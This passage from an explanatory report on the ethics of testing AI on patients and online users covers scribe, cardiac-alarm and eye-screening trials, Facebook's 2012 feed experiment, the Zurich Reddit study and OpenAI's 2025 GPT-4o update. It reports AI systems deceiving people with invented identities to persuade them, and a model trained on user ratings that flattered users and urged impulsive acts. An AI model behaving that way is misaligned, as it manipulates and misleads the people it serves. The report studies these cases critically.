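In the next stage some clinicians begin to rely on the output, and its mistakes can reach patients. From June to August 2025, 15 nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the University of California Davis Medical Center tried an AI scribe, which records a visit and drafts the clinical note. Wright, Seaters and DeLemos (2026) report in *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* that these clinicians used it in 5,403 of 8,100 visits.

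No review board considered the pilot. The medical center does not require board approval for projects whose sole purpose is to evaluate or improve a local service, and a governance team of lawyers, senior doctors and managers treated the pilot as such a project. Wright and colleagues say they aimed to assess the effect on work and answer the unions' concerns, not to produce generalisable knowledge. They also published the results and called their approach a "potentially scalable framework". The definition of research depends on purpose, so it allowed this classification, although readers elsewhere may use the findings as they would a study's.

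Clinicians still had to ask patients for permission to record, because California law forbids recording a private conversation without the consent of everyone in it. They also had to stop recording if the conversation turned to abortion, contraception, fertility or gender-affirming care. Patients could therefore refuse to be recorded, but agreeing to a recording did not mean they had agreed to take part in a test. The staff had more influence over the pilot itself. Their unions received 30 days' notice, negotiated with the medical center, helped choose which clinicians would take part and secured a promise that use would be optional.

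The medical center tracked the number of AI notes, the share of drafted text that clinicians kept, the time they spent on notes and the share of visits they completed on the same day. None of these directly measured whether the notes were accurate. Clinicians kept 78% of the text on average, which could mean that the drafts were good or that nobody checked them closely. They spent 6 minutes on each note, while colleagues outside the pilot spent 14, but those colleagues worked in other specialties. A board might have asked the center to compare a sample of notes with the recordings.

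Review boards sometimes examine projects labelled as quality improvement. UW Health in Wisconsin introduced software that screens hospital patients for opioid misuse as part of a quality-improvement programme. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* reports that the university's board classed the study as research on existing records, found it exempt and accepted a waiver of consent. At Erasmus University Medical Center in the Netherlands, nurses tried alerts for patients at risk of pressure sores. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts*, the ethics committee ruled that the Dutch law on medical research did not apply and that the study did not need consent. Both projects had an outside check that the scribe pilot lacked, but neither hospital had to ask patients for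 consent.

### A randomized trial of a cardiac-arrest alarm

Four South Korean hospitals have since tested DeepCARS, the cardiac-arrest alarm that Inha University Hospital had earlier tried without randomization. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, called VITAL-MD. The software uses heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature to give each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts the hospital's rapid response team, which may decide not to act.

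The trial has a stepped-wedge design, in which all the hospitals switch from usual care to the alarm, in random order. The investigators divided the 12 months to March 2026 into five phases. All four hospitals spent the first phase without the alarm, then one whole hospital switched at each step, with a week's gap to separate the two periods. The trial included every adult admitted to the general wards, an expected 73,000 people. The main analysis will compare cardiac arrests among the roughly 7,000 whose score passes the threshold at least once. The investigators expect the results in 2027.

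Each hospital began with a silent trial, in which the software scored patients but only a research coordinator could see the scores. Across the year, the hospitals spent half of their combined time without the alarm, so about 3,500 of the 7,000 high-risk patients would fall in that period. When planning the trial, the investigators assumed that the alarm would cut cardiac arrests among high-risk patients from 6.7% to 4.0%. If they are right, going without the alarm would mean about 95 more arrests among those 3,500 patients. But usual care at all four hospitals relied on conventional warning scores, so without the trial the other 3,500 might have gone without the alarm as well.

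The review boards of all four hospitals waived consent. Kim and colleagues argue that the trial posed minimal risk because the alarm supplements standard care with optional advice. Their own description weakens this claim, since DeepCARS replaced the early warning scores that staff had been using. A nurse who saw a reassuringly low score could no longer compare it with the old one. Losing the old scores may still have done patients little harm, since a Cochrane review of the evidence found that they may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths. The evidence on newer alarms is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite one randomized trial in which an AI risk display failed to improve outcomes and another in which a warning system reduced deaths.

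An independent safety board reviewed the data three times, first when the second hospital switched. It would examine the trial more closely if the adjusted rate of cardiac arrest was more than 50% higher than in the same months of earlier years. Staff could report suspected harm at any time, which gave some protection against smaller increases. These safeguards were better than those in the kidney alert trial, which had only one formal interim analysis. But the team was watching for a 50% rise in cardiac arrests, so it must have considered harm possible.

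Kim and colleagues also argue that the waiver did not harm patients' rights or welfare, because patients kept their access to standard care. That access protects their welfare, but someone could still object to helping the alarm's maker, VUNO, test its product. Several investigators work for VUNO, and its servers hold the trial data, but the team limited the company's role. Hospitals remove identifying details first, VUNO's staff cannot read the outcomes until the database is final, and nobody may reuse the data for other purposes.

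The strongest argument for not seeking individual consent is the third, that asking everyone was infeasible and could have biased the results. The sickest patients, whom the alarm is meant for, are often the least able to discuss a consent form, and a trial that left them out could not have shown whether the alarm worked. But this argument does not justify failing to tell patients about the trial. The protocol includes no plan to inform them, although a leaflet on admission would hardly have affected the results, since patients cannot see the scores. Kim and colleagues even give the waiver as one reason for not involving patients in the design. When a team cannot ask each person, it has more reason to consult patients' representatives, as American rules require in emergency research.

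### Trials of software that makes the diagnosis

Staff can overrule the Korean alarm, but an autonomous system gives a diagnosis or recommendation without a specialist checking it first. ACCESS, the first randomized trial of such a system funded by the US National Institutes of Health, tested eye exams for young people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness. According to *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*, one group received the usual referral to an eye doctor, and the other had an AI exam at the diabetes clinic, with a result in ten minutes. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* that the AI exam improved screening and follow-up.

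The clinic met each patient and assigned them individually, so the Korean argument from scale would have been weak here. The harder problem is what to tell families. For *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, Youssef, Nichol and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 investigators, six from ACCESS and five from other eye-screening trials. The investigators thought the usual principles of research ethics still applied, but they doubted that patients understood how far developers might use their data after a trial. They also asked how to explain the risk faced by groups that were scarce in the earlier data, which is still unknown. Some doubted that review boards were ready to assess that risk.

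Fair selection is another concern. Young people who rarely see a doctor may gain most from an on-the-spot exam, but they are also the hardest to recruit. Youssef and colleagues point out that a trial may overstate the benefit for patients at other clinics, which a consent form cannot fix. A well-equipped trial clinic can send a child with a positive result straight to an eye doctor, while a clinic that later buys the system may have no one to refer the child to.

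The same research group put these questions to a wider panel, using ACCESS as the example. *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, which seeks agreement through repeated rounds of questions. The 14 American experts included bioethicists, eye doctors, AI specialists and patient advocates. Twelve answered open questions in the first round, and ten rated statements from 1 to 5 in the second. The researchers defined consensus as at least 80% agreement, or eight of the ten raters. Nine statements reached consensus, two had moderate agreement and four split the panel. The experts disagreed over whether evaluating AI differs much from evaluating any other treatment.

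After a final meeting with 13 panelists, the researchers published nine recommendations. On consent, they advise telling patients what role the AI plays in decisions about their care and whether anyone may use their data beyond the trial. The others ask investigators to:

- compare the training data with the people in the trial;
- decide beforehand what gap in performance between groups would stop or change the system's use;
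- test it in the kinds of clinic that will use it;
- deal with existing inequalities before wider use;
- record how patients and clinicians shaped the design;
- compare the system with current care;
- check that patients can get follow-up treatment;
- work out who will bear the costs.

This is useful advice for a trial like ACCESS, but it assumes the patient will be given a consent form, so it doesn't help the Korean boards decide when to do without one. The panel was also small, and one of the study's co-authors, Michael Abramoff, helped run ACCESS and is a director of Digital Diagnostics, which makes AI eye exams.

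### Does consent follow risk?

If hospitals matched consent to risk, patients would have most say over the systems that could hurt them most. In these five cases they did not:

| Evaluation | What could go wrong for patients | Who reviewed it | What patients had to agree to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's 12 silent models | Someone misuses their live records | The hospital, as quality improvement | Nothing |
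| Dutch pressure-sore alerts | Nurses overlook someone at risk | Ethics committee, which found the research law did not apply | Nothing |
| Wisconsin opioid screener | The software misses or wrongly suggests misuse | Review board, which found the study exempt | Nothing |
| UC Davis scribe | Errors enter the record, or a private conversation leaks | The medical center's own committees | The recording |
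| VITAL-MD | Staff respond too late to a cardiac arrest | Four review boards | Nothing |

Riskier systems generally got more review. The alarm, which could affect whether people lived, went to four boards and had an independent safety board, while Stanford's invisible models were reviewed only inside the hospital. But whether patients were asked for consent did not depend on risk. They could refuse the software that wrote notes, but had no say over the software that might delay help in an emergency. They could refuse the note-writing software because California regulates recordings, and that privacy law would have applied even if the software had been in use for years.

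There is a practical reason for some of this difference, beyond legal accident. If a patient refuses a scribe, the clinician can type the note, but if a patient refuses a ward-wide alarm, the hospital has to keep the old scoring system running for that patient and staff have to remember who is on which system. It makes sense to offer a choice where the hospital can easily honour a refusal. That does not justify failing to tell patients about an alarm, because telling them does not require the hospital to switch it off. These five cases from three countries are too few to establish what most hospitals do.

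### What patients want to be told

Some patients seem to draw the same distinction between being told about AI and being able to refuse it. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine American hospital sites and interviewed 20 of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the statement that all patients should be informed about how AI is used in their care scored 4.48 on average. The right to opt out scored 3.33, close to neutral, and letting AI alone decide on treatment scored 1.38. Interviewees wanted to hear about AI early, before any emergency, and from their own clinician.

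Stein and colleagues propose three levels of communication based on these answers. For low-risk systems, a general notice is enough. For intermediate ones, such as AI scribes, the clinician should tell the patient and get a simple agreement, much as before putting in a drip. High-risk systems, including those that act on their own or that clinicians tend to follow without question, need full informed consent. Intermediate systems also need full consent if refusing them would endanger the patient, so that the patient understands what refusal would mean.

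By this standard, the clinicians at UC Davis did roughly what they should have. The Korean patients should have received at least a notice, and more if staff tended to trust the score without checking it. But Stein and colleagues asked about AI in ordinary care, and people might want a stronger right to refuse if they knew the hospital was still testing whether the software worked. The group was also unrepresentative, since 20 of the 21 participants were white, 17 had at least a bachelor's degree, and all had volunteered to advise a hospital. A language model did the first analysis of the interviews. In a test on three transcripts, its coding agreed only moderately well with that of human coders, though about as well as they agreed with one another.

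The case for telling patients is strongest when no clinician has checked the result. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) makes this case for sub-Saharan Africa, where hospitals and health programmes use AI partly because specialists are scarce. In Tanzania, software checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in places that may have no one trained to read them. In Zambia, studies showed that AI could detect eye disease and tuberculosis accurately, but did not establish whether patients knew that AI had been used to assess them. In Ghana, mobile phone chatbots collect symptoms and advise people whether to seek care, without a clinician involved.

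Brown and Yamoah argue that accountability normally follows the person who makes the decision. A patient knows whom to question when a doctor signs off on a result, but if software issues it without review and the patient believes a doctor made the judgement, they don't know there is anything to question. Someone with tuberculosis whom the software wrongly clears may go home, stay untreated and infect others. If they knew that a program had read the X-ray, they might ask for a second opinion when their cough continued. Some patients will guess that a computer was involved, but Brown and Yamoah argue that protection should not depend on how much a person knows about technology.

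They therefore want health workers to tell patients, in their own language, that a computer analysed their data and that they may ask for a human review. A spoken sentence or a short message on the phone would be enough, and they prefer either to a long form that few people will read. They would also require every system to let a person stop or check its output before anyone acts on it.

That last demand is the difficult one, because a clinic that uses the software for lack of a radiologist cannot easily offer a radiologist's review. Holding every result until a radiologist is available could delay treatment for people with tuberculosis. Brown and Yamoah recognise that researchers still have to find out whether such reviews are feasible, and they present their principles as hypotheses, without new evidence from patients. A clinic with no second reader still has a duty to inform people, and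 it can tell them that a machine made the judgement, that the machine can be wrong, and when to come back.

### Updates after launch

Testing continues after a hospital adopts a system, because patients, equipment and habits change. In *The HALO Model*, Zai, Adibuzzaman and colleagues (2026) recommend that hospitals track a model's performance continuously, adjust or retrain it when its predictions drift, and retire it if necessary. They note that many health systems lack the means to do this. They also recommend checking performance, safety, fairness, transparency and security throughout, but do not include patients' consent to the changes among these checks.

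Monitoring may itself call for an experiment. If an alarm works, staff rescue the patients it flags, so the cardiac arrests it predicted do not happen and it looks wrong. Corbin and colleagues warn that naively updating a model on such data can do more harm than good. They suggest sometimes deciding at random whether to show the output, so that the hospital can measure the model's true accuracy. This is harder to justify than a silent trial before launch, because the hospital has already adopted the alarm in the belief that its warnings help, and it would be hiding some of them from the staff treating its patients.

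In the US, the FDA can authorise a set of future changes to an AI device as part of the first application to market it, so the manufacturer doesn't have to file a new one for each change (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The agency issued its final guidance in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a predetermined change control plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact.

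The maker of a cardiac-arrest alarm might plan to retrain it on newer records and adjust its threshold. The maker would specify the tests each new version must pass and assess what could go wrong. If the FDA accepted the plan, the maker could release those versions without returning to the agency. Patients could then benefit from corrections sooner, and the FDA would have seen the rules for changing the device before any change was made.

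The plan governs whether the maker may change a device it sells. None of its three parts covers whether a hospital should tell patients about the change or ask them to agree to it. A teenager who accepts an AI eye exam one year may get a different version the next, and the consent form from the first visit would then describe software the clinic no longer uses.

Such a plan could still make consent easier, because the maker has already told the FDA what kinds of changes it intends to make and how it will test them. A hospital could put this information into plain language and give it to patients before their first exam.

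## What happened when online users were tested without being told?

A company can change a website or a chatbot for some of its users and compare the results without telling anyone, whereas hospitals that test software on patients usually have to explain to someone why they are not asking for consent. Most such company tests stay private, so public debate has centred on a few cases that became known. In 2012 Facebook altered what nearly 700,000 people saw from their friends. In 2024 and 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum whose members thought they were talking to people. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT's model that flattered its users, partly because the company had trained it on their ratings.

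### Facebook's emotion experiment

Facebook's News Feed shows people a selection of their friends' posts. From 11 to 18 January 2012, the company changed that selection for 689,003 randomly chosen people who used the site in English. For some it left out posts containing positive words, and for others posts containing negative words. Each time the feed loaded, such a post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's account number. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages, and private messages did not change. Two comparison groups lost a similar share of posts, chosen without regard to emotion.

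Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, counted the emotional words in more than three million posts that users in the test wrote during the week. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, positive words as a share of all words fell by 0.1 percentage points, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06 points. PBS reported that Adam Kramer, who ran the test at Facebook, described the effect as one fewer emotional word per thousand over the following week.

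Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through the network, but they had counted words and could not tell what anyone felt. Someone whose friends seemed gloomy may have held back a cheerful post out of tact. The researchers also argued that a tiny effect matters on a site of Facebook's size, where it would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. If they are right, the harm is also harder to dismiss. The change can hardly have mattered to most people, but the only condition for selection that the paper mentions is using Facebook in English, so the test may have included teenagers and people with depression. An average across 155,000 people could not have revealed serious harm to one of them.

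No university review board examined the plan. Two of the three authors had been at Cornell University, and its board concluded that Jeffrey Hancock, the professor, was not directly engaged in research on people because Facebook had run the test independently and he had seen only the results. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) compares the different accounts, which are hard to reconcile. The published study lists all three authors as having designed the research, while Cornell described its researchers' part before the analysis as "initial discussions". Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for the journal *PNAS*, said the authors had told her that Cornell's board approved the study as work on an existing dataset. Mollen gives the Facebook study as a possible case of research ethics arbitrage.

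Critics objected mainly that users had agreed only to the standard terms and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical review (Bit by Bit, *Emotional Contagion*). In July 2014 Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and that the editors had thought it appropriate to publish. He was still concerned that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Facebook apologised that October (The Cornell Daily Sun, *Facebook Offers Apology Following News Feed Study Involving Cornell Professor*, 2014), and Meyer (2014) commented on changes it had made to its research practices in *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*.

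Scholars were more divided than the press. Alex London, whose limits on research risk apply to everyone regardless of profession, thought that explicit consent was unnecessary, although asking for it would have been better. He told Carnegie Mellon University, where he teaches, that comparing the study with the worst abuses in research history encouraged people to see all research as suspect. He and four co-authors defended this view in *Nature* on behalf of 27 other ethicists. Fiske's emails contain the usual argument for leniency, that the test resembled users' everyday experience because Facebook filters feeds all the time.

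That is a good argument that the risk was low, but a weaker reason for not asking users. They might expect Facebook to choose posts that interest them, though they had no reason to expect it to hide their friends' good news to see whether they became less cheerful.

### AI-written arguments on Reddit

The Zurich researchers' software took part in the conversation rather than only filtering what people said to one another. On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a mark called a delta to replies that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used deltas to measure how persuasive language models are.

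Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions, which they assigned to posts at random. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, another model also processed the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third used a model that the researchers had trained on earlier replies that had won deltas. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, another model chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

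The draft covers comments on 1,061 posts. The team discarded the posts that had since disappeared from the forum and analysed the remaining 478. Replies that used personal traits won a delta 18% of the time, those without them 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%. Guessing members' personal traits, one of the most intrusive parts of the design, therefore made no measurable difference. Human replies won a delta 3% of the time, but that average includes careless replies, so it is easy to beat. The personalised replies also did better than about 99% of individual users who posted regularly. Discarding more than half the posts may have distorted all these rates, if people who changed their minds were more or less likely to delete their posts.

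The comments were also posted under false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) found that the writer claimed some identity in 43% of the 1,532 comments in the archive that the moderators later released. They add that the researchers had instructed the models not to prioritise ethical considerations. The invented identities appear in so many comments that they seem unlikely to be slips that the reviewing researcher missed.

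According to the draft, the university's ethics committee had approved the study. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee reviewed it in April 2024, as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation, and considered it exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments and Reddit's ban on misleading impersonation, and they told nobody on the forum until they had finished collecting data.

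The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, and on 26 April they told the forum's members. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts, and Lee said it was preparing formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but at first it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish. They also apologised and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The ethics committee said it would review such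 studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

### Would asking have spoiled the result?

The researchers told the moderators that revealing that an AI had written the comments would have made the study unfeasible. In the draft, they pointed out that most earlier experiments on AI persuasion paid people who knew that researchers were observing them, and who may not react as they would in an ordinary argument. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they also claimed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. They argued that their work could help online communities protect themselves from people who would use the same methods maliciously.

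This is a serious argument, but only against telling every member in advance. People who know they may be arguing with a machine will probably read its replies differently, and nobody can defend a forum against hidden bots without some idea of what those bots can do. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* that she would allow a study without individual consent if it met the usual conditions for a waiver, the knowledge was worth it, and researchers explained what they did as soon as possible afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

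Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, much as researchers ask a school before they study its pupils. The researchers could have asked the moderators privately without alerting the members. Ho (2025) reports that the moderators would have refused. The researchers would then have had to go elsewhere. But a likely refusal is a poor reason for not asking, and in the American system such a refusal weighs against a waiver.

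Hurst thought the invented trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. She conceded that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen the problem. But a committee could have limited in advance what the models were allowed to write. A rule against claiming any personal identity would have been simple to state and to check, and the researchers were already reading each comment.

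Some of the harm was to the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The researchers reported in their draft that members never raised concerns about AI during the test, and took this as a sign of how easily malicious bots could blend in. It also means that members had no chance to protect themselves from the researchers' own bots. Reviewers who only add up the risk to each participant would probably miss the damage to members' trust in one another.

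The moderators contrasted the Zurich study with OpenAI's tests, in which the company used a downloaded copy of the forum to measure how persuasive its models were. Those tests were much less intrusive because nobody on the forum received an AI-written reply, but an archive can't show how a particular person would have answered a new argument.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI's change to GPT-4o began as routine product development. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published by the company, explains that several reward signals together score the model's answers during training. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been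 keeping flattery in check.

Before the launch, tests on stored examples generally looked good. The company then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch checks specifically tested for flattery. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and launched the model.

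OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model praised people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

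The A/B test could show whether people liked the new answers, but not whether the answers were good for them. Someone may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encourages them to send a furious email. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Later research suggests that flattery can do harm that a rating would not record. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) reports that people who had talked to a flattering chatbot were less likely to apologise or make amends. If so, some of the harm fell on people who had never used ChatGPT.

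In OpenAI's defence, it tried the model on a few people before giving it to everyone, reversed the change within days and published a candid account of its mistakes. Asking for consent would not have prevented the problem, since users who agreed to the A/B test would presumably have liked the flattery just as much. A better measure, or more trust in the testers, might have caught it. Far more people used the flattering model after the launch than during the test, which raises the question, taken up in the next section, of whether testing a change on some people is worse than making it for everyone.

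### What made some of these tests worse than others?

The Zurich study differs most clearly from the others in its use of deception. Facebook and OpenAI did not tell people about their tests, but the Zurich accounts gave false information relevant to the argument. A member who changed their mind about sexual violence because a supposed survivor disagreed with them had relied on invented testimony. They could learn afterwards that an AI was involved and still not know how much of their new opinion rested on that testimony.

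Experiments run for profit are not always more seriously wrong than others. The Zurich researchers worked for a university on a question of public importance, yet they deceived people far more than either company did. But profit can influence what an experimenter measures. A company has a direct interest in whether people like a product and keep using it, and a weaker one in whether it makes them quarrel with their families. Facebook studied emotion partly because it wanted to know whether emotional posts were more engaging.

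People outside Facebook learned of its experiment mainly because the results were published. Companies may conclude that it is safer not to publish, and London and his co-authors warned of this in the title of their *Nature* article, "Misjudgments will drive social trials underground". In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research called the Zurich experiment unethical, but thought it likely that industry was running many more unethical experiments with generative AI and with less oversight. It therefore wants regulators to require transparency about experiments on the public, whoever runs them. Such a rule would remove the advantage that companies now gain by keeping quiet.

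Withholding results also has a drawback, because people on the forum had already endured the intrusion. The university made this point when it refused to block publication, but the moderators worried that publication would reward the researchers and encourage others. The outcome was a reasonable compromise, though nobody planned it: the researchers received no credit for a published paper, and the draft and the comments remained available for others to study.

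None of the three tests was fully reversible. Facebook's feeds went back to normal after a week, and OpenAI restored the old model in about a day, but neither company could undo what users had done in the meantime, such as leaving a job after a chatbot praised the idea. The Zurich researchers could stop using their data, but they could not restore members' confidence that the people they argue with are real. Reversing a change quickly limits how many people it reaches, so it helps most when harm builds up slowly and does little for someone who acts on bad advice the same evening.

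### Can terms of service count as consent?

Kramer and colleagues wrote that their test was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts, and that this amounted to informed consent. EPIC, an American privacy group, pointed out that the policy in force during the experiment in January 2012 did not mention research, testing or analysis. Facebook added those uses in May 2012. The company replied that its privacy policy gave consent whether or not it used the word "research" (Vincent, 2014, *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*).

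Even the later wording would not have met the National Commission's standard for valid consent, because users could not tell from a clause allowing "research" that the company might remove friends' cheerful posts. Few people read such agreements, and Facebook did not check whether users had understood them. Under the terms, users could refuse the experiments only by giving up the whole service. Hospital patients who refuse broad consent, by contrast, still receive treatment.

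It is reasonable to treat terms of service as limited permission for changes that users would recognise as ordinary development of the service. Anyone who signs up for a ranked feed or a chatbot accepts that the company will keep changing it, and asking permission for every small change would soon teach users to click without reading. OpenAI's update arguably fell within that permission, and the company was at fault mainly for what the model did and for releasing it without notice. Facebook's test is harder to classify because most users knew in general that the company selected posts, but fewer would have expected it to select them for their effect on mood.

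Reddit's rules, by contrast, prohibited misleading impersonation, and this forum also prohibited undisclosed AI, so a member who had read the rules carefully had more reason than one who had not to assume they were talking to a person. Lee said that Reddit had not known about the study either, though the company's permission could not have replaced its users' consent.

### What does it cost to ask?

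Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, including Hancock from the Facebook study, later ran a similar experiment with participants' consent, published in *Science* in 2025. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 users of the social network X agreed to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days without needing X's cooperation. It showed them more or fewer posts hostile to democratic norms or to the other party. Their feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Because participants knew they were in a study, the researchers could ask them how they felt, whereas Facebook had to infer its users' feelings from the words they chose.

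The main cost was in numbers. As a rule of thumb, a study needs about 16 divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations, in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Facebook's largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, so

16 ÷ 0.02² = 40,000 people per group,

or 160,000 for its four groups. A browser extension would struggle to recruit that many. Facebook itself could have shown a one-click invitation, and if one user in twenty had accepted, it would have needed to show the invitation to 3.2 million people. This was well within the company's reach. The volunteers might have differed from other users, and they might have watched their feeds more suspiciously, so the company would have learned somewhat less about everyone else.

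In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants consented to take part but did not learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Across nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people, the AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, a much tougher comparison than the average Reddit comment. Unlike members of r/ChangeMyView, these participants knew they were in an experiment, yet the researchers could still keep secret who was an AI, which the Zurich researchers had considered impossible.

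A study can use stronger deception and still have participants' consent if a board approves it and people learn the truth afterwards. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot with a hidden incentive to steer them. The researchers left out dangerous subjects such as self-harm, and at the end of the session they revealed the incentive and invited questions. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory had to go through a correction before leaving.

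Asking for consent can even improve the evidence, because researchers can stay in touch with people who have agreed to take part. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers measured British adults' opinions before and after a conversation and again a month later, when between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked to an AI about one of eight real petitions and then decided whether to sign. A delta on Reddit is a public gesture in a forum that rewards changing one's mind, and it doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted or whether the person acted on it.

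The Zurich researchers were nonetheless right to doubt experiments in artificial settings. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was about 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The usual survey experiment puts people in a political argument they would seldom choose to have with a chatbot, so Kalla concludes that such experiments probably overstate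 the danger to democracy.

The artificial setting did distort the results, but researchers could discover this by enrolling people in a longer and more natural study. Kalla's findings do not settle what happened on Reddit, because the participants knew they were using a chatbot and most had probably not come to it for arguments against their own opinions. Members of r/ChangeMyView had asked for such arguments and believed that people were writing them.

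Researchers could study that situation with consent by setting up a forum whose members agree in advance that some accounts may be bots. The members would be on their guard, so the results would probably understate how well hidden bots persuade unsuspecting people. The opt-in testing phase OpenAI promised after withdrawing the flattering model will have a different bias. People who volunteer to try a new chatbot early may be unusually fond of chatbots, so a company that relies on their approval could make the same mistake again.

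## Is testing a system on some people worse than imposing it on everyone?

OpenAI could release its flattering model to every user without asking anyone, and most companies and public agencies change their services the same way. An organisation that first tries a change on half its users, to see whether it works, runs a greater risk of scandal. In 2018, the press reported that Pearson Education, which sells teaching software, had randomly assigned schools to three versions of a program for mathematics and computer science students, and critics condemned the company. Two versions displayed encouraging messages while students worked on problems, and the third, like the earlier software, displayed none. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, point out that, as far as they know, nobody had complained about the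 earlier software, and that few people would have minded if every student had received the messages. In the test, students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so a company that relied on intuition might have given everyone the worse version.

Michelle Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, had already argued that such reactions often rest on a mistake she calls the A/B illusion. Her example is a chief executive who suspects that some employees save too little for retirement. The executive may send everyone a letter that says how much colleagues of the same age save, or everyone a letter that doesn't, without anyone's consent. If she sends each letter to a random half of the staff, she finds out which one works, and no employee receives a letter that she could not have sent to everyone. She can't announce the test without spoiling it, because employees would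 respond differently. Meyer argues that comparing the letters is acceptable if each letter is.

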